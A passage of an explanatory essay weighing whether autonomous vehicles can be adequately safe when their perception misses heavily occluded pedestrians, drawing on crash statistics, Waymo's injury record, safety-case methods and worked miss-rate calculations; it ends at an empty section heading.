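# Can driverless perception be adequate if it misses heavily occluded pedestrians?

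## Hidden pedestrians, missed detections and the meaning of adequate

A driverless car's perception system uses software to turn readings from cameras, radar and lidar into a list of objects with their positions and movements. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Perception works well for pedestrians in plain view, but much less well under occlusion, when another object or person blocks part or all of a pedestrian from a sensor's view. *Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning* (2024), which introduced a collection of road scenes with hidden pedestrians, still described detection under occlusion as limited, despite significant progress in pedestrian detection generally. Whether a car with that weakness can be good enough for public roads depends a good deal on what goes wrong when somebody steps out from behind something.

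### A child between parked cars

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h along a street lined with parked cars, and a seven-year-old is standing between two of them, about to cross. While the nearer parked car covers her completely, no sensor on the approaching car receives any signal from her. Then she steps forward, and the top of her head shows above a bonnet. The head usually appears first. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) notes that in one large set of street images, obstacles mostly hide the lower body and leave the upper part visible. The camera now captures her as a small patch of pixels, and the lidar gets perhaps two or three returns from her.

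The next step is detection, usually by a deep neural network. For each object, the network outputs a box around the object's position, a category such as "pedestrian" or "truck", and a confidence. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an article from the German applied-research organisation Fraunhofer, explains confidence as a measure of how likely the category is to be right. One image gives a position but no speed, so tracking software links detections from successive images into a path and uses it to estimate the child's speed and direction.

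Prediction estimates where a pedestrian will be over the next second or two. Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, simulated a child emerging from behind an obstacle and computed a range of positions she might reach a moment later. Their software then calculated what fraction of those positions overlapped with the car's future position. Once the fraction passed one half, the software compared the time the car needed to brake with the time left before impact, and it triggered an emergency stop when the two were nearly equal. The simulation allowed a delay of 0.2 seconds for tracking and another 0.2 for the brakes.

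Those delays matter because the car covers 11.1 metres every second, so 0.4 seconds uses up 4.4 metres before it slows at all. For the braking itself, Hamdane, Serre and colleagues (2015), in *Issues and challenges for pedestrian active safety systems*, used the standard formula

d = v² / 2a + 0.3 m

where v is the speed, a the deceleration, and the last term a small clearance in front of the pedestrian. With hard braking on a dry road (8 m/s²) this gives 8.0 metres. Altogether the car needs roughly 12.5 metres from the moment the child comes into view.

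Suppose a child comes into view two metres from the car's path. If she walks at 1.83 m/s, the speed Hamdane and colleagues assumed for children of five to nine, she reaches it in 1.1 seconds. The car has about 12 metres in which to stop, which is roughly the distance it needs. If she runs at 3.94 m/s, she reaches the path in half a second. The car then has only 5.6 metres and would hit her even if it detected her instantly.

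Hamdane and colleagues reconstructed 100 real crashes on a computer, 60 from Adelaide and 40 from the south of France, and replayed them with a simulated automatic braking system. A system that reacted instantly would have avoided up to 83% of the collisions. The share fell to 75% with half a second between first view and braking, 64% with one second, and about 8% with two seconds. These figures are generous because the simulated camera never missed anyone who was fully in view within 40 metres.

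### Failures of perception and failures of driving

"The car did not see her" can describe three different failures, and they call for different repairs.

Perhaps the child's head and shoulders were visible above the bonnet for two seconds and the detector missed her. A person looking at the camera image could have found her, so this is plainly a failure of perception. Gilroy and colleagues found such misses in their own tests when motion blur or low resolution degraded the image, or when a person's outline resembled the background. How bad a miss is depends on how much of the person was visible, and the categories for this differ between datasets. A child with 70% of her body hidden is heavily occluded in CityPersons, a collection of labelled street images whose heavy class runs from 35% to 75%, but only moderately occluded in EuroCity Persons, where the top class begins at 80%. Any figure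 for "heavily occluded" pedestrians should therefore be given with its cut-off.

If the detector did report her, but too late, it is harder to tell where the fault lies. If she had been partly visible for a second and a half, and the software spent most of that time below its confidence threshold or waiting for a stable track, perception failed. If she ran out and was in view for only half a second, the detector may have worked perfectly. A useful check is whether an ideal detector with no delay would have prevented the impact at that speed. It would not have done so for the running child, so any fault lies in how the car was driving before she appeared.

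In the remaining case, the pedestrian is fully hidden and a given sensor has no direct view of them, so improving the detector does not help. Schratter and colleagues model this with a simple rule: the car always detects a person in the open and never detects one behind an obstacle. Their car could still treat every hidden spot as possibly occupied and slow down beforehand. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, likewise handle the hidden child entirely through the choice of speed, and point out that quite small gaps can conceal a child, so such places are common in any town. The perception system must still report where the blocked areas are, because otherwise the planner has no basis for slowing down.

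Whether a pedestrian is fully hidden depends on the sensor. A lidar on the roof may have a clear view over a bonnet that blocks a radar in the bumper. When every sensor's view is blocked, some researchers look for information from elsewhere. *V2V-based Collision-avoidance Decision Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles Interacting with Fully Occluded Pedestrians* (2023) proposes radio messages between vehicles for cases where cars in the next lanes hide a pedestrian, arguing that combining lidar with radar helps only with partly occluded people. *Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning* tries to infer a hidden person's presence from cues in the rest of the scene. Such an inference is useful as a warning about a place, but it gives the car no position to track.

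Small pedestrians raise a problem much like partial occlusion. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a 1.8-metre adult 20 metres away fills 90 rows of pixels, and a 1.2-metre child at the same distance fills 60, as many as the adult would at 30 metres. If only the top quarter of the child shows, 15 rows remain, which is what a fully visible adult would fill at 120 metres. Distance reduces lidar data more sharply, since the number of returns falls roughly with the square of the distance. *Primary Pedestrian Crash Scenarios* (Jermakian and Zuby, 2011), a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, lists children's small stature as a possible obstacle to recognising them as pedestrians at all. The distant adult is easier to detect in time, because a car approaching at 11 metres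 per second gets many more images before the situation is urgent, whereas it gets very few of a child 15 metres ahead behind a bonnet.

### Misses and false alarms

The miss rate is the share of pedestrians present that the detector fails to report:

miss rate = missed pedestrians / all pedestrians present

If a set of images contains 200 pedestrians and the detector reports 180 of them, the miss rate is 10%. That average can hide a much higher miss rate for heavily occluded pedestrians. If 20 of the 200 were heavily occluded and the detector missed 12 of those, its miss rate would be 60% for that group and about 4% for everyone else. Fraunhofer similarly criticizes benchmarks in general, saying that a single averaged score supports few conclusions about a network's weak points.

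A false alarm, the report of a pedestrian where none exists, is the opposite of a missed detection. Both errors depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the software discards a detection. Suppose a detector gives a visible adult a confidence of 0.95, a litter bin 0.40, and the top of a mostly hidden child's head 0.35. With the threshold at 0.5, it reports the adult and misses the child. With the threshold at 0.3, it also reports the child, but it reports the bin as a pedestrian too. No threshold can include the child and exclude the bin, because the bin scores higher. Only a better detector or another sensor can separate them.

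A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 in an hour, so one false pedestrian detection per thousand images would mean 36 false alarms an hour. If the car braked hard for each, passengers would suffer and the driver behind might run into it. Tracking software can filter out most false alarms by waiting until a detection appears in several images. But waiting for two more images delays the car's response by 0.2 seconds, in which it travels 2.2 metres at 40 km/h, and this may also delay its response to a real child who is only partly visible.

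A car can also brake needlessly after correctly detecting a real pedestrian, if the software wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will walk into its path. Schratter and colleagues tested for this by adding scenes that called for no emergency stop. In two, a pedestrian crossed and cleared the car by 0.9 metres, and in another, an obstacle stood at the roadside with nobody behind it. Without such scenes, a car that braked at everything would get a perfect score. The crash reconstructions by Hamdane and colleagues include no comparable check, which is another reason to treat their 83% as an upper limit.

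### How often a blocked view figures in crashes

Investigators who reconstruct crashes between cars and pedestrians find that something blocked the view in a large minority of them. The largest recent count comes from Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* (AEB is autonomous emergency braking), which covers crashes where the car and the pedestrian crossed paths in straight lines. The view was obstructed in 41% of 1,017 such crashes in Germany from 2003 to 2022. In Swedish insurance files from 2019 to 2024, it was obstructed in 37% of 275 crashes and unknown in at least another 23%. Straight crossings make up between 52% and 69% of all car-to-pedestrian crashes in their data, so obstructed straight crossings alone would account for about a fifth or more of the German total. Hamdane and colleagues found an obstructed view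 in 22% of 100 French and Australian crashes, though they chose cases with reliable speeds and impact points rather than a random sample. For deaths, *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) cites earlier research in which crossing pedestrians with a sight obstruction account for up to about 33% of fatal pedestrian accidents in Germany over two decades.

Police records give much lower numbers. Jermakian and Zuby examined the three most common American pedestrian crash situations from 2005 to 2009, in which about 215,000 pedestrians were struck and 12,124 killed. They found a recorded view obstruction for 13% of those struck and 17% of those killed. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025) gives a figure of 6% for the 12,689 vehicles in fatal or serious pedestrian collisions between 2020 and 2024 for which police had recorded a contributing factor.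 The British category covers only stationary or parked vehicles, and officers assign it quickly, often without extensive investigation. Jermakian and Zuby thought their own figure was probably an undercount, although the American codes also include objects inside the car that would not block an external sensor's view. The in-depth studies are a better guide to how often the problem arises.

Occlusion is more common among child pedestrian casualties than adult ones. The Department for Transport's *Facts on Child Casualties* (2015) covers pedestrian casualties in Great Britain in 2013 where an officer attended and recorded a contributing factor. Police noted that a stationary or parked vehicle had masked the pedestrian for 1,254 of 4,929 children under 16 (25%) and 1,210 of 12,589 adults (10%). These figures rest on police opinion, but careless recording alone is unlikely to explain so wide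 a gap. The reconstructions by Hamdane and colleagues point the same way, as 62% of the 24 running pedestrians in their sample were children, typically masked by another vehicle. The parked cars are often there legally. UDV's *Accident risk of parking for pedestrians and cyclists*, a study of 46 cities by the German insurers' accident research body, linked almost one in five urban injury accidents involving pedestrians or cyclists to parking, more than half of them indirectly and mostly through blocked views.

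These percentages don't show when the view cleared, which is what matters most for automatic braking. *Time-to-collision analysis of pedestrian and pedal-cycle accidents* (Lenard, Welsh and Danton, 2018) gives this timing for 175 pedestrians struck by cars in two English regions between 2000 and 2010, 70 of them under 16. Three seconds before impact, something blocked the driver's view of 90 of the 175. At two seconds the number was 66, and at one second it was 25. Most of the hidden pedestrians came into view before the crash, many of them between one and two seconds before impact, when a few tenths of a second in detection and tracking can decide the outcome. For the last 25, about one in seven of the 175, braking on sight would seldom have been enough at ordinary town speeds. These figures describe the view of human drivers from one seat. A car with sensors on its roof and corners will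 have somewhat different blind areas, and the crash record doesn't show how many of these pedestrians its detector would have found.

### A detector, a vehicle or a fleet

"Adequate" can describe a detector, in which case labelled images are enough to judge it. Fraunhofer gives a detection rate above 99% as an example of what safety engineers expect, and says that current networks fall short. It also suggests restricting a network's approved use, for instance to people who are 50 to 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half concealed. The child behind the bonnet falls outside those limits, so a detector could meet such a specification and still miss her every time.

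Judging the vehicle means considering everything that might compensate for a missed pedestrian, such as a second sensor or a slower approach. Graubohm and colleagues calculate that avoiding collisions with hidden pedestrians would require dramatically lower speeds, even without worst-case assumptions. A developer therefore has to decide which collisions to treat as unavoidable, a decision the researchers consider too large for developers to make alone. Because all the vehicles in a fleet run the same software, the developer's choice applies on every street the fleet serves, whereas each human driver is responsible only for their own speed. The results of the developer's choice appear as injuries per kilometre.

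Three views of adequacy follow from these different objects of judgement. In the first, a fleet is adequate if it causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces, a condition known as positive risk balance. The second assesses the vehicle as a whole, so a detector's misses matter only to the extent that they leave an unreasonable risk after accounting for speed, braking and the other sensors. The third requires the system to meet a separate standard for heavily occluded pedestrians, however good its average performance.

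## The view that fewer injuries overall are enough

People who think a positive risk balance is enough judge a driverless fleet by the number of people it injures. They count an injury the same whether or not the pedestrian was hidden, so a high miss rate for heavily occluded pedestrians matters to them only if it raises the total. German and Swedish crash records show that human drivers hit hidden pedestrians too.

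Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the federal transport minister, stated this view in 2017. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, lists among the commission's key findings that automated driving is "an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers". This makes automated driving a duty rather than merely permissible, so once the condition is met, anyone who wants to keep the cars off the road has to justify the accidents that result. The condition concerns the total number of accidents and includes no separate requirement for any group of victims.

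### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, set out the argument about delay in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which models road deaths over time under three rules for releasing driverless cars. Improve10 allows release once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, while Improve75 and Improve90 require them to be 75% and 90% safer. Nobody knew how quickly the cars would spread or improve, so Kalra and Groves compared 500 scenarios of introduction, adoption and improvement, as RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains.

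Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that Improve10 saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in every combination of conditions the researchers explored in the long term. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

Most of that saving comes long after release, because it depends on the cars becoming safer and more widely used. In one year, 35,200 people died on American roads, according to a 2016 speech quoted in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 350 of those deaths. If they did all the driving and were 90% safer, they would prevent about 31,700. RAND argues that the cars improve faster once they are on the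 road.

These assumptions largely settle the answer. If the first cars are already safer than human drivers, and releasing them early doesn't slow their spread or improvement, early release can't do worse than waiting. But it could do worse if an early death turned the public against the technology. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes two crashes that were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and later a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A fleet that often hit people stepping out from behind vans might provoke the same reaction, and then the cars would prevent fewer injuries later.

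The release rules also use a single overall measure of safety. A car that was 10% safer in total would pass Improve10 even if it killed more children between parked cars than human drivers do.

More recent figures from the driverless taxi company Waymo can be used to estimate the harm caused by delay. In March 2026 Waymo estimated that its fleet, then driving over 4 million miles a week, was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, suspending the service for six months would mean about 23 more such crashes. The British government uses a similar argument in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles. It proposes to require no higher standard than that of a careful and competent human driver, partly because it expects a higher one to delay deployment and its safety benefits.

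### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the main peer-reviewed test of whether a fleet meets the condition. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025, and Waymo counts it among its own safety research. The crash data come from reports that American regulators require, and Waymo supplied the mileage.

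According to Waymo, the researchers built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and miles travelled in the areas where its cars operate, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They then corrected for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are never reported to the police, so every 68 recorded crashes count as 100. Finally, they gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have higher crash rates. They counted a crash if anybody was hurt, inside or outside the car, whoever was at fault.

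The British consultation cites the study's finding of 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the benchmark. Kusano and colleagues found that this reduction was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone was unlikely to explain it. They also reported a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than under human driving.

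By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with the 93 expected from the human benchmark, a reduction of 93%. Seven is a small count, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 14, so the reduction would lie between roughly 84% and 97% if the benchmark were exact. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark figure would be about 63, and the reduction would still be 89%.

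Crashes causing any injury were 82% less frequent than in the benchmark, and those causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because they are too rare for its mileage to show a statistically significant difference.

Teoh and colleagues, who work at or with the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar overall result with a different method. They compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles. They removed trivial crashes from Waymo's count instead of adding unreported crashes to the human count. After reading the description of each incident, they kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

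Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian. The pedestrian crash rate was 0.24 times the human rate, but the confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 1.69, so the data were compatible with anything from 97% fewer pedestrian crashes to 69% more. The institute's study therefore supports the claim about crashes in general much better than the claim about pedestrians, which still depends mainly on Waymo's analysis.

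The two benchmarks for human drivers differ widely. Waymo's latest is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.49. The percentages agree because each team counted Waymo's crashes in a way that matched its benchmark. Comparing Waymo's higher count of its own injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles, with Teoh and colleagues' lower human rate would still give a 55% reduction. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because it sets every reported injury against only those the police recorded, and the periods differ.

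### Objections to the benchmark

The most common complaint is that the average human driver is a poor standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low" in its headline about the institute's findings. Teoh and colleagues write that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a fleet safe, since the human crash rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that its comparison measures how its cars change the status quo. It adds that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody has good data on how many miles they drive.

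That is a good reply if the standard is positive risk balance, because a fleet that replaces some drunk driving prevents some of the injuries it causes. But many robotaxi trips would otherwise have been taxi or ride-hail trips with a professional driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) therefore compared automated cars with human-driven Uber and other ride-hail trips in San Francisco. It found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers, though it had only about one million miles of data from Waymo's driverless pilot. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with ride-hail drivers across a wide range of crash outcomes. If ride-hail drivers are safer than average, the real benefit is smaller than 82%, but on Waymo's figures they would have to be more than five times safer to eliminate the benefit.

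Extra traffic could also reduce the benefit or, as Teoh and colleagues warn, even reverse it. Waymo answers that its service would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. Its own crash rates suggest a larger margin. At a rate 82% lower than that of human drivers, replacing one human-driven mile avoids enough crashes to offset about four and a half extra miles by the fleet.

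Injury counts may be lower for driverless cars partly because many of them have no occupants to hurt. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the institute's sample. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes of several driverless operators and found that someone was hurt in 28% of them, against 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had people inside, the share was 44%. Jang concludes that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes are down by 82% as well. Empty cars matter little to the pedestrian figures, because an empty car can injure a pedestrian just as badly as an occupied one.

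Almost all this evidence concerns one company, which is a more serious limit. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but lacked adequate mileage figures to calculate a comparable rate. American regulators require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so outsiders cannot check the risk balance of a company that keeps its mileage private. The institute's president, David Harkey, says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars have driven only on urban roads the company had already mapped.

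Waymo decides whether each version of its system is safe enough before releasing it. It bases that decision on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. It later uses its crash record to check whether the decision was sound, but does not treat the record as proof that the cars are safe enough.

### What an average can hide

A fleet can injure far fewer people overall and still be more dangerous than human drivers to hidden pedestrians. Suppose human driving in a city injures 100 pedestrians a year, and a driverless fleet covering the same miles has the record below. The numbers are invented, and the 68% is unrelated to the institute's result.

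| Pedestrians injured in a year | Human driving | Driverless fleet | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In view | 80 | 8 | −90% |
| Hidden | 20 | 24 | +20% |
| Total | 100 | 32 | −68% |

Phones don't distract a driverless system, so the fleet's cars rarely hit anyone in plain view. But if the detector is slow to recognise a pedestrian when only their head shows above a bonnet, and the cars pass parked vans faster than a cautious person would, they may hit more of the people who step out than human drivers do. A report that gave only the total number of injuries would still show a large improvement.

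People who think a lower total is enough can accept every number in the table. The fleet reduces injuries by 68 a year overall. Refusing to allow it would prevent 4 injuries a year to hidden pedestrians but cause 72 to pedestrians in view, and it is hard to see how an official could justify that to those 72 people.

That reply needs the premise that sparing some people can make up for injuring others. The premise is easier to accept when the same people face both dangers. Suppose a share h of someone's risk under human driving comes from encounters in which they are hidden. The fleet would multiply their total risk by

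0.1 × (1 − h) + 1.2 × h = 0.1 + 1.1h

For the average pedestrian, h is 0.2 and the result is 0.32, the same 68% reduction as before. For children, the British police figures suggest an h of about 0.25, and the risk would still fall by about 62%. Only someone with more than 82% of their risk in hidden encounters would be worse off, perhaps a child who plays on a street lined with parked cars and rarely walks anywhere else. The fleet lowers the expected risk for nearly everyone else, so for them the reply doesn't have to trade one person's safety for another's. Adding up injuries can't settle whether the gains of the many justify a greater risk for that child, because that is a question of fairness between groups.

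The reply also depends on there being only two choices, to accept the fleet as it is or to refuse it. Suppose six months of work would halve the injuries to hidden pedestrians, from 24 a year to 12. Keeping the cars off the road during that time would lead to 34 more injuries, since human drivers would injure 50 people in six months and the fleet only 16. Releasing the cars at once and making the repair while they operate would avoid those extra injuries. But if the developer would make the repair only when forced to, the delay would make up for them in a little under three years, by preventing 12 injuries a year. So the case for immediate release depends partly on what the developer does afterwards, much as RAND's larger totals depend on improvement after release. A regulator could also allow the cars on the road at once and set a deadline for the repair.

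Waymo's published totals do not separate hidden pedestrians from those in view, so they cannot show directly whether its record resembles the table. They do limit how bad its record with hidden pedestrians could be. In the worst case, all 7 of its pedestrian injury crashes involved someone hidden. If hidden pedestrians made up 20% of the 93 crashes expected under human driving, human drivers would have had about 19 such crashes, and Waymo's reduction would be at least 62%. At 13%, the share with a recorded view obstruction in the American police data, the expected number would be 12 and the reduction at least 42%, though with counts this small, chance could account for the difference. If the share is below about 7.5%, as it may well be for heavily occluded children, the total cannot rule out an increase.

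## The view that the whole vehicle, not the detector, must pass

A fleet has an injury record only after its cars have driven millions of miles, so a developer needs other evidence to decide whether to release a car. Supporters of a whole-vehicle standard rely on the design and testing of the complete car, and accept that its detector will miss people in some images.

There are good reasons for this view. A camera that takes ten images a second has many chances to find a pedestrian who is in view for several seconds. Radar or lidar may pick up a person the camera software missed, and the car can slow down where something blocks its view. Many misses are harmless because the pedestrian is far away or walking in the other direction. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) argues that a sensing failure with no effect on safe driving should not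 count as a failure. *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2022) applies similar reasoning to detector tests, relating each detection to the worst threat of collision that the pedestrian's movements could create.

A miss rate of 40% on single images doesn't show how often a car will hit people. That depends on how the misses are distributed, and the developer has to work it out in the safety case.

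### Linking missed images to crashes

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found a gap in the middle of existing safety cases. One earlier template had a limit of 89 crashes per million miles at the top and a detector that recognised traffic lights in 87% of images at the bottom, with no account of how the second figure affected the first. Their own method fills the gap by multiplying three quantities for each dangerous situation:

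crash rate = how often the situation arises × chance of a dangerous sequence of misses × chance that the sequence ends in a crash

In one worked example, a car drives towards a stopped car at up to 40 km/h and scans it with lidar ten times a second. One miss does no harm, because the tracking software keeps the stopped car in its record until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. In simulation, the moving car crashed only if it then went about another half-second, or five more scans, without braking. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses, and the whole approach lasts up to 55 scans.

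On real street recordings, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary scans, which the researchers raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. At that rate, if misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 scans is about 1 in 87,000. In crowded scenes the detector missed slightly fewer, 4.5%, but the test data contained only 67 such scans, so the allowance for sampling error raised the rate to 11% and the chance of 14 or more misses to about 1 in 490. Crowded scenes made up 3.5% of the data but contributed almost nine-tenths of the final estimate. A developer with few test images of heavily occluded pedestrians would face the same difficulty.

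The combined upper bound was about one crash in 10,000 approaches. At the researchers' assumed rate of one approach every 500 metres, that is one crash every 5,000 kilometres from a single hazard, which nobody would accept. The true rate should be much lower, because the calculation treats every sequence of 14 misses as a crash and the simulated car's hardest braking was only 2.86 m/s², about a third of what a car can manage on a dry road. Still, the example shows that much work remains to get from a fairly good detector to a tolerable calculated crash rate.

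A stopped car is also an easier case than a child stepping out from behind a van. The tracking software already has a record of the car, so it can keep tracking the car through a gap in detections. It has no record of the child and usually needs several detections to create one.

### Requirements for a pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, derived detector requirements from the vehicle's duty to stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. Assuming a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking on a damp road, they concluded that the detector must identify, from 50 metres away, anyone on the crossing or within a metre of it. The standard braking formula gives about 25 metres for the braking itself, so their figure leaves a wide margin.

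They also required the detector to place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position, and to miss each person in at most one image out of five. They chose the one-in-five limit because the next stage of the software ignores changes that last for a single image, and the camera takes 30 images a second. The limit lets testers count the misses for each person over a run of images, which bear directly on whether the vehicle stops.

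Nobody has yet counted them for this detector. Gauerhof and colleagues trained a network on public recordings from North America and Eastern Europe and measured its benchmark score on separate images, but they had no software to check the one-in-five limit. Most pedestrians in the recordings were also much closer than 50 metres. The researchers concluded that the public data could not satisfy their safety requirements. Their scenario also assumes that people cross only at the crossing, which excludes the child between parked cars.

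### SMIRK, a complete published example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that calls for 34 pieces of evidence, from safety requirements to test logs.

SMIRK's radar finds an object ahead and calculates the time to a collision. If that is less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. A second network, the main part of what the researchers call a safety cage, then checks whether the detected object resembles the pedestrians in the training images. SMIRK brakes only if the cage accepts the detection. The cage is meant to prevent braking for objects such as traffic cones.

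The researchers deliberately chose easy conditions. SMIRK drives on a country road on a clear day, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a steady speed, and there are no other objects that could hide the pedestrian.

Engineers who had not helped to develop the detector tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The main results were as follows.

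| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, and the cage corrected that but caused many more misses. Borg and colleagues report that the complete system met every requirement. But the last line of the table uses the limit from their list of requirements, while they apply a limit of 3% in their results. With the cage switched on, SMIRK meets only the looser limit.

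The occlusion results also have a narrow scope, because "occluded" here means that the edge of the image cuts off part of the person, and the tests included nobody behind a parked car. The detector alone missed 16% of these cut-off people, and the system with the cage missed 22%. The detector missed 165 people in this group, the same as its total number of misses within 50 metres, which suggests that the edge of the image had cut off every person it missed at close range. Such people appeared in only about 1% of the close-range images, so the low average miss rate of 0.18% is almost no guide to how often the detector misses them.

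The cage's errors were just as uneven. The test images contained three simulated figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The cage added 2,762 misses across all distances, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object in every later image, so more images of the same man would not help.

In the driving tests, SMIRK avoided a collision in 23 of 25 scenarios with pedestrians. In the other two, it braked at the first opportunity, but the pedestrians were so close that even a perfect detector would not have prevented a collision. One was 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, which hit her at 11 km/h. The other ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and braking barely slowed the car from 58 km/h.

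The safety case sets no target for harm for the whole vehicle. The researchers took the minimum detection rate of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in simulation that it was good enough for SMIRK, so a reader cannot tell how many collisions a 7% miss rate would allow on a road. They also judged a missed pedestrian to be highly controllable because the driver can still brake. That is reasonable for a driver-assistance system, but a driverless car has no driver to brake.

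### An allowed miss rate from a vehicle target

A made-up example shows what a derivation from a vehicle target would look like. Suppose a developer decides that its cars may hit at most one emerging pedestrian in 10 million miles. Suppose also that pedestrians emerge from behind something, on a collision course, 20 times per million miles. The cars then have 200 such encounters in 10 million miles and may fail in one of them, so the allowed failure rate is

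1 / 200 = 0.5% per encounter

Suppose a detector misses 40% of heavily occluded pedestrians in any one image. For simplicity, suppose also that one detection is enough to prevent a collision and that every undetected encounter ends in one. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing someone in n consecutive images is 0.4 to the power n. With five images it is 1.0%, twice the allowed rate of 0.5%. With six it is 0.4%, which is within the limit. The vehicle can therefore meet a strict target even though its detector performs poorly on single images.

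Now suppose that the detector misses 10% of these people in every image, perhaps because their clothing resembles the background. To keep the average at 40%, it must miss the other 90% of people in a third of their images. The chance of missing a person throughout is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)ⁿ

and it never falls below 10%, however many images the camera takes.

| Images before the car must brake | Collisions per 10 million miles if misses are independent | Collisions if the detector always misses 10% of people |
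|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 26.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 20.7 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 20.0 |

On single images the two detectors score the same, but after six images one causes 25 times as many collisions as the other. To meet the target, the developer would have to show that its cars persistently miss fewer than one in 200 of these people. An average miss rate per image can't show that, so the developer has to follow each person through the whole encounter and count how many the detector doesn't find in time.

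The independent case also overstates performance because it counts one detection as enough, and real tracking software seldom acts on just one. If the software needs two, the car in the example needs nine images instead of six to meet the target. At ten images a second, that takes 0.9 seconds, and all nine must arrive while there is still time to brake. A child who runs out from between parked cars may be in view for only half a second.

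A faster camera would supply more images in that time, but they would be more alike. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) assumed that images taken less than a metre apart are probably highly correlated, and that little correlation remains after the car has driven 10 metres. At 40 km/h, a car travels less than 6 metres while taking six images at ten a second. This working assumption therefore suggests that six images give the detector far fewer than six independent chances to detect a pedestrian.

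Not every persistent miss would lead to a collision, because the pedestrian might stop or the car might already be going slowly enough. But to reduce 20 collisions to one, these protections would have to prevent 95% of them, and the safety case would need evidence that they do.

### Whether misses persist from image to image

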